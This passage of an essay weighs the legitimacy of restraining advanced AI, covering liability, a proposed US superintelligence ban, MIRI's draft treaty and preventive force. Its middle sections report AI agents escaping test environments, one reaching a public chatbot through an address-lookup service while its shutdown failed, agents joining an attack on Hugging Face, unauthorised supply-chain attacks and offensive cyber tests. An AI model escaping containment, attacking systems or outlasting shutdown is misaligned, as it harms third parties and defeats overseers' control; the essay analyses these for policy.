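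Steel's reply shows that precaution does not have to be paralysing. But whoever chooses the threshold has a lot of influence over the result, and if the threshold is a billion deaths, the principle does not count 500,000 deaths at all. The efficiency requirement partly corrects this, because the government would have to prefer a less harmful precaution that met the same standard, such as training models only in secure facilities.

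### Shavell on regulation and liability

A government could also let companies take risks and make them pay for any harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether this works better than regulating in advance: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the whole harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

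A company's ability to pay matters, as Dean Ball shows in Hyperdimensional with the example of a company worth $800 billion whose model helps someone do $5 trillion of damage. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $800 million, because it can't lose more than it has. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the danger would be worth the cost to the public but not to the company's owners. Compulsory insurance would not close the gap, since no insurer could pay $5 trillion either.

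A company might also escape a lawsuit because investigators can't tell which model carried out an attack, particularly if the attacker ran a copy on stolen computers. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working courts to hear the case.

Companies usually know their own products best, which favours liability over regulation. AI labs know their models best in many respects, but they may not foresee what a new model can do, and an agency that tests several companies' models may notice a danger that none of them has seen. Liability is also usually cheaper to run, because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, while inspectors must check careful companies too. But only a handful of companies train the largest models, so inspecting them all would cost little compared with a disaster.

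So liability is a poor way to prevent a $5 trillion cyberattack, but Shavell's conditions do not show that the regulation should be a ban. In this example, requiring the $2 billion safeguard would correct the company's incentives without stopping its work.

### Punishing what a system could do

Del Schlangen objects in Reason that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI systems because of their abilities, even if they had never hurt anyone. Many laws that hardly anyone opposes work the same way. Under American law, a person who knowingly keeps a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies can go to prison for up to ten years, even if the agent never leaves storage. Sanders and Casar compare their bill's penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which also apply before anyone detonates one.

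But the law on biological agents permits research and medical uses, while the bill bans a system that can greatly accelerate AI research whether its owner wants to build a superintelligence or speed up a translation app.

The owner of a jar of anthrax also usually knows what is in it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant's rifle could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun that he had to register. He said he had not known that it could. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he did know. The AI bill also punishes recklessness, so prosecutors would not have to prove knowledge.

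An accidental spill of anthrax can kill people, while a model that speeds up AI research does no harm until someone uses it to build something dangerous. The legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch argued in the 1990s that it is generally unfair to blame one person for what another may later choose to do. The state could instead forbid building the dangerous thing. The bill's defenders reasonably reply that if a model could improve itself over a weekend without any human decision, officials might have no later step at which to intervene.

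Schlangen's complaint is also stronger against the prison terms than against the restrictions. Officials may quarantine a traveller who caught a deadly disease through no fault of his own, but they may not punish him for being infectious. Similarly, the danger posed by a model can justify an order to secure it or stop running it, but a prison term of up to 20 years also requires serious fault by the developer, such as defying a clear order. Failing to foresee what a new model could do would not usually count as serious fault.

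### The British cyber tests

Two events in late 2026 provided evidence on whether a model's abilities are dangerous enough to justify such an order. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether advanced models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the institute's hardest test so far, Zero Energy. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an AISI test on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

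Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building the test network with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's three models performed very differently on it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
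| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are unlikely to be luck, since a model that normally succeeded three times in four would do this only about 3 percent of the time.

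But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had no active defenders, and a real company's security team might have noticed the attack and stopped it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

A test on real software and hardware gave less dramatic results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges Irregular rated hard, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent. Neither model solved any of the challenges rated elite, the highest difficulty level.

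The AISI models were also doing what the testers had asked, so their results don't show that they would do the same without permission. Evidence on that question is mixed. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. But in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings could both be correct, because a model can behave better in general and worse in one kind of situation. OpenAI also acknowledges that the models' ability to recognise a test limits its results.

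These tests are strong evidence that a criminal who obtained such a model without its safeguards could do serious damage. They make Ball's $5 trillion attack easier to believe but don't show how likely it is. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require a model to do far more than break into one company.

### The September escape

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent, a model that can carry out tasks by itself, on a search for information. The agent was not supposed to have internet access, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) explains that it could still reach a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. The agent found it could use this service to send questions to a public chatbot.

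OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown system failed. The agent kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models.

OpenAI had paused training once before, in late July, after thousands of its agents escaped their test environment and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. It later disclosed dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. On 18 August it announced better security and monitoring, and the September agent escaped about a month later.

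Unlike the AISI tests, this happened outside a simulation. It showed that a leading company could not reliably contain its own model, even just after an embarrassing failure had given it a strong reason to try. That undermines any argument against regulation that depends on labs' assurances about their own security.

On the other hand, asking a chatbot for help with a search is far less serious than seizing power, and nobody has shown that this agent had any larger aim. A company's shutdown system can fail without the model resisting it, and a model that did resist would be much more dangerous. The July attack is better evidence that agents can cause harm together, but OpenAI stopped that too. A company paused twice without a law forcing it to, but the public has no guarantee that the next company will do the same.

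Under Steel's principle, this record makes a large AI-driven cyberattack more than scientifically plausible, and it supports compulsory security standards for training and testing. The case for banning superintelligence depends on further inferences, that future models will be much more capable than these and that developers still won't be able to contain them.

### The costs of delay

A ban would also have victims. If AI would have produced a cancer drug in 2030 and a ban delays it until 2035, the drug would have saved some of the people who die in between, but it would be hard to tell which. The number of victims depends on what the ban covers. Casar says the bill would restrict only the most advanced AI systems, so work on a specialised program for designing drugs might continue. If so, the bill would cause fewer deaths than a ban that also stopped medical AI.

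In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live if humanity spread through space. Delaying that expansion by a year would lose a vast number of possible lives, but extinction would lose all of them. He calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point.

More recently, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people who are already alive. They will all die eventually without an enormous advance in medicine, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Suppose superintelligence cut everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Someone with 40 years left would then live longer on average if it were built at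 once than if it were never built, even with a 97 percent chance that it would kill them.

That figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, while most supporters of a pause want to build it later or at least leave the question open. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. On Bostrom's optimistic assumption about medicine, those people would lose their chance of a much longer life if we waited a year, but the wait would be worthwhile for people in general if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. An 80-year-old, who has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within the year, would need a much larger reduction, while a 20-year-old would need only about 0.1 points. A long pause would therefore burden old and sick people most, which matters if Hansson is right that risks and benefits must be fairly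 shared.

The same assumption changes the result for the hypothetical ban. If superintelligence were ready today and would prevent nearly all deaths, a five-year ban would lead to about 300 million deaths instead of 500,000, and the break-even risk would be about 1 in 27 instead of 1 in 16,000. So people who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about a ban if one of them expects far more from AI medicine than the other. There is little evidence yet for either expectation.

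Shorter restraints are easier to justify. At the original rate of 100,000 lives a year, a 30-day review would lead to about 8,200 deaths. Even if the review removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would break even at a risk of about 1 in 9,700.

Bostrom favours moving quickly towards advanced AI and then being ready to pause briefly near the end, when researchers can learn most because they have the actual system to study. The Sanders and Casar pause would instead begin immediately and last until a new department was ready. Bostrom's timing makes better use of each month of delay, but it works only if developers recognise the dangerous stage when they reach it and can still stop. In September, OpenAI needed more than two and a half hours to stop one agent after the alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that a central system can now cut off a model's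 output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A government relying on a late pause would need to test that system before the dangerous stage.

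## Whether one state may restrain AI development in another

Most grounds for a state's authority do not extend past its borders. An American official might get a law or court order compelling OpenAI to use its halt system, but could not compel a lab in Hangzhou to stop anything. An American engineer who hates a pause could at least vote in elections for the Congress that passed it, which an engineer in Hangzhou could not do. Kant's public body acts in the name of the people who live under it, and Congress does not govern people in China. Raz's theory could reach further, since a foreign agency might be a better guide than one's own judgment, but a Chinese lab has reason to suspect that Washington's safety advice also protects the American lead in AI.

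The danger doesn't stop at the border. A model trained in Hangzhou could shut down a hospital in Ohio.

### How far a harm reaches

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky sorts products by whom they endanger. If a product threatens only customers who know the risk, he would normally leave the decision to them and the company. If it might kill someone standing nearby, as cigarette smoke can, cities and countries can try different laws and people can decide where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, it calls for international negotiations and treaties. He puts superintelligence in this last group. He says he told the backers of a proposed American ban on new data centres that a superintelligence in a foreign data centre could kill them just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

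His levels resemble the principle of subsidiarity, which Rost describes as placing authority at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. A town can regulate smoking in its restaurants, but an AI system that threatens every country is beyond what any one of them can handle alone.

This shows that some problems need a wider authority, but it doesn't follow that any particular state has that authority. Suppose a dam in one country is badly cracked and would flood a town across the border if it failed. The townspeople have a strong claim that the dam's owner should repair it. If it starts to give way, they might be justified in crossing the border to open the sluices. But their parliament would not gain the right to make laws for the country upstream or license its engineers.

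Kant's argument about neighbours applies to countries too. If two states disagree about how much danger one may impose on the other, neither has the right to settle it alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most readers take Kant to have wanted only a loose league of nations, though some find in his later work a case for a "state of nation states" with more power to coerce. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, doubts that people in different countries yet depend on one another so much that justice between them requires a common legal order that substantially erodes state sovereignty. Superintelligence might be an exception, but that would support a common authority over superintelligence, not over trade or taxes.

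### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published a detailed proposal for such an authority in November 2025. The proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

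The agreement would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders and Casar pause. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the agreement's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to a well-funded university lab's.

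The most unusual part is a ban on research into better general-purpose AI methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues explain that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to about a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 within five years, and anyone could train it without telling the inspectors. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits working.

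A technical body would track chips and inspect facilities, and the two leading powers, the United States and China, would also use their own intelligence services to monitor every country. An Executive Council would oversee the technical body, with those two countries as its only members at first. If the council called for an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have to give access within 24 hours. But the council would decide by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own soil, while no other country could.

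Enforcement would normally begin with sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its hardware, even in a country that never signed. They would have to explain the action publicly, keep it proportionate and stop once the threat was gone. They could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The council would review each attack afterwards. If it also decided these reviews by consensus, it could not find either power at fault without that power's agreement.

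### Yudkowsky on airstrikes

Yudkowsky had already argued for this kind of enforcement in Time magazine in 2023, writing that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some opponents of AI regulation then accused him of wanting to bomb or even "nuke" data centres, and a few treated the sentence as a coded appeal for private attacks. Those accusations misrepresent him. He was describing how states might enforce an agreed ban with conventional weapons, and he rejects private force.

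Critics raised a stronger objection, that most treaties bind only the states that sign them. Yudkowsky conceded that threatening a country outside the agreement would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. Others asked why he had mentioned airstrikes at all. He answers in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a threat prevents war only if the other side understands it. On one view, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic language as a sign of weakness.

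His hardest case is North Korea, which he credits with about 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips and ignored every warning, he would have the allies destroy the building. He doubts that North Korea would reply with nuclear weapons, but accepts the risk that it might. If it did, many of the dead would probably be in South Korea or Japan. Those countries would therefore have a strong claim to take part in the decision, but the draft gives neither a seat on the council.

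### The consent of states

Consent is the easiest way to justify enforcing the agreement against states that join it. A government that signed the enforcement article has agreed that others may act against its secret projects, much as a company that accepts arbitration has agreed to be bound by the award. This justification does not apply to governments that never signed.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane think consent matters less than this suggests. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006), they point out that a dictator's signature can't confer legitimacy, because the dictator has none. A weak democracy's signature may not be voluntary either, because staying outside a body such as the World Trade Organization would harm it too much. MIRI's draft raises the same doubt, because Scher and colleagues suggest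 offering reluctant countries access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, imposing sanctions on them. Kenya might sign on those terms without thinking them fair.

Buchanan and Keohane also deny that a global institution needs every state's consent to be legitimate, since requiring it would give tyrannies a veto. They do presume that such an institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. For AI, one could add that people in a country outside the agreement never consented to the risk from a foreign superintelligence. Respecting consent therefore can't simply mean leaving every government alone.

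### Buchanan's tests for a global institution

In place of consent, Buchanan and Keohane ask whether an institution avoids persistent serious injustice, whether it brings benefits that no feasible alternative could match, and whether it follows its own rules and goals. They weigh these criteria together, so an institution that does very well on one may be legitimate despite some weakness on another. Outsiders often can't check any of the criteria directly, so Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need.

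If the danger is as great as MIRI believes, its draft agreement does well on benefit, because no country could get the same protection alone. Nobody can yet judge whether the technical body would follow its own rules. The draft is weak on openness because the results of its model tests would be secret by default. A country facing an airstrike would need to see the evidence against it, even if other information stayed secret.

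The draft is also weak on whom the officials answer to. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. The AI council would likewise answer to Washington and Beijing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchanan did not think, in his 2003 book *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination*, that states need equal weight in international bodies. He worried more about technical elites who are not accountable to ordinary citizens, so adding seats for more governments would not address his concern.

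Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, make a more demanding argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They complain that writers on AI governance usually judge it only by its outcomes. In their view, political legitimacy also depends on how decisions are made, and requires at least a democratic minimum. They conclude that much existing global AI governance lacks properties that legitimacy requires.

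The proposed council does badly by this standard. Its two members govern about a fifth of the world's people, most of whom can't vote their government out. Buchanan and Keohane would answer that a worldwide democracy isn't possible now, because there is no global public and many states are undemocratic. That is a good reason not to wait for a world parliament before limiting AI, but it doesn't justify leaving everyone else out. Elected legislatures could ratify the limits and renew them every few years, and countries likely to suffer retaliation could have a vote on any use of force.

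### Self-defence against a distant threat

A state attacked without warning may defend itself without asking permission. Scher and colleagues rely on this right, citing Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require acting before a superintelligence exists. But Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its writers were not well versed in international law.

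Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, as when enemy bombers are already on the runway. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, discuss the harder case of force against harm that is neither happening nor imminent. The case for self-defence is weakest here, because the defender knows least. The bomber pilots already have their orders, but a foreign lab may never build a superintelligence, may build one that stays under control, or may change its mind. The defender also has time to try other measures. And the lab's engineers probably intend no harm to anyone, so the attacker can't say that they brought the attack on themselves.

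Some invented numbers show how a change in one assumption can reverse the case for an attack. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the intelligence about a secret site is right, a 20 percent chance that such a site would produce a superintelligence, and a 30 percent chance that the superintelligence would then kill all 8 billion people. If bombing the site has a 50 percent chance of preventing this, it saves about 170 million lives on average. If it also carries a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people, the expected deaths from war are 50 million, so the attack looks justified. But if another lab would probably repeat the work, and bombing has only a 10 percent chance of preventing the disaster, it saves about 34 million lives on average and no longer looks justified. Nobody knows any of these figures well enough for the calculation to justify starting a war.

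If the United States may bomb a Chinese data centre on the basis of a forecast, China may bomb an American one on the same basis, and each has a reason to strike first.

In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to keep Saddam Hussein from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, but found no active nuclear programme or stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that consensus for another preventive war would be close to impossible. Israel and then the United States nevertheless bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Governments will evidently carry out preventive attacks without a consensus, which makes rules for such attacks more urgent.

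Buchanan and Keohane proposed that a state wanting to use preventive force should first have to present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body judge the action afterwards. If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies. The state would face penalties if its claims turned out to be false or its force excessive, and states that had wrongly opposed the action could face them too. MIRI's draft also includes a review, but the reviewers would be the powers most likely to have carried out the bombing.

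The case is different if a model has already escaped from a foreign data centre and is shutting down hospitals in other countries while its owners refuse to switch it off. The harm has then begun, and the victims' governments could defend themselves, much as the townspeople could open the failing dam's sluices.

### The unequal bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

MIRI modelled its opening article on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970 and has been joined by nearly every country. Yudkowsky takes comfort from the treaty. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so some people in the 1940s and 1950s were wrong to think that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting them.

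The treaty is openly unequal. It recognises only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because they had exploded a device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. India, which never joined, has long called the arrangement discriminatory.

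Countries without nuclear weapons had good reason to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it let five states keep theirs, because each was safer if its neighbours had none either. An unequal rule can be justified to the people it disadvantages if they do better under it than without it. But the five also owed the others something in return, and their failure to deliver it weakens their standing to demand compliance from anyone else.

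An AI agreement would be fairer in one way, since it would forbid superintelligence to everyone, including the two countries closest to building it. But it would also repeat the 1967 cut-off. The draft stops new training above the limit while allowing existing models to stay in use, so American and Chinese companies would keep systems that nobody else could lawfully match. The obvious thing to offer in return would be access to those systems on fair terms, and the countries offering it should deliver it early, because the disarmament promise was not kept.

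The nuclear treaty does not support bombing non-members. It binds only its members, lets them withdraw on three months' notice and authorises nobody to use force. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the remaining members could ensure that the departing state lacked the means to build a superintelligence.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nuclear weapons were controllable partly by luck, because making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough. Any physics student there could have destroyed a city, and some eventually would have done so.

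Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far humanity has not drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one, and that civilisation will almost certainly be devastated when someone draws it unless the world is much better governed by then. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

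If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, preventive policing and global governance could protect us against most black balls. Preventive policing would let each state stop any individual from preparing an act of mass destruction. Global governance would make states cooperate even when their vital interests conflict. A state that refused to watch its citizens closely enough, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would be a "delinquent" in Bostrom's terms, like a failed state that shelters pirates.

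He illustrates the policing with a device that everyone must wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors all day. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 percent of world output. He doesn't recommend it outright. He warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and that even an unused surveillance system amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism". He claims only that the hypothesis gives us one reason for such powers, which other reasons may outweigh.

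*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* rejects even that claim and regards the wearable camera as mostly a rhetorical device. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and stresses the harm of relying too much on governance. Bostrom's argument also concerns what would work, not who has the right to do it. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single dominant superpower that imposed safety on everyone else would be satisfactory in theory. Kant would regard this as one state imposing its private will, even if it saved many lives.

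Lasting tyranny would itself be a catastrophe, and restraints on AI that made it likely could be worse than a moderate risk from AI. The seriousness of this objection depends on the hardware that dangerous training requires. As long as it takes thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can monitor data centres and leave homes alone. If ordinary computers became enough, inspectors would have to monitor everyone or give up enforcement. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable, and propose the research ban partly to avoid it.

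But the research ban would also harm AI researchers. Officials would interview them and track where they worked, and the top companies alone employ about 5,000 technical staff. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because an aligned superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They may be right, but the inspectors would still be dangerous unless their powers were narrow and independent courts oversaw them, and China's government is not known for limited powers or independent courts.

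### A ban in one country

If no agreement is reached, Congress could still pass a domestic ban. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause might gain less now. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

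A ban that threatens people with prison faces a serious objection if another country would soon build the same system anyway. On any view that justifies restraint by the harm it prevents, a ban that prevents no harm is unjust. Setting an example for other countries doesn't change that unless some of them are likely to follow it. An engineer would have a strong complaint if she faced 20 years in prison under a ban that only meant the same system was built in Hangzhou a few months later.

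But the objection applies only to dangers that one developer anywhere can impose on everybody, and much of the harm from AI is not like that. If American labs cause six of every ten serious break-ins by escaped models, better security at those labs can prevent most of those six, whatever Chinese labs do. A government also owes it to people abroad not to let its own companies endanger them, even if a rival government does.

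Even for superintelligence, a delay of a few months could be worthwhile if researchers used it to fix a known fault, or diplomats to finish a treaty. Congress could also make a long pause depend on a matching Chinese law, so that American developers bore the burden only when it achieved something. But such a condition may not be met. The treaty banning nuclear tests, adopted in 1996, still hasn't taken effect because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it haven't.

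The United States can put some pressure on other countries without claiming authority over them. Refusing to sell chips to a foreign state is not force against it, just as a shopkeeper does not coerce a customer by refusing to sell dynamite. The refusal could be effective because the supply chain depends on a few companies. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The foreign policy clause in the Sanders and Casar bill is easiest to defend where it relies on such export controls and on international agreements.

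### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from agreeing to anything like MIRI's draft. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but he can't compel anyone to negotiate.

Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

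The American and Chinese governments have been talking to each other instead. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while in the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control".

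MIRI expects any agreement to come in stages. The two powers would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could verify. The incident channel is one of the early steps. Neither government has yet accepted a limit on training that the other could check.
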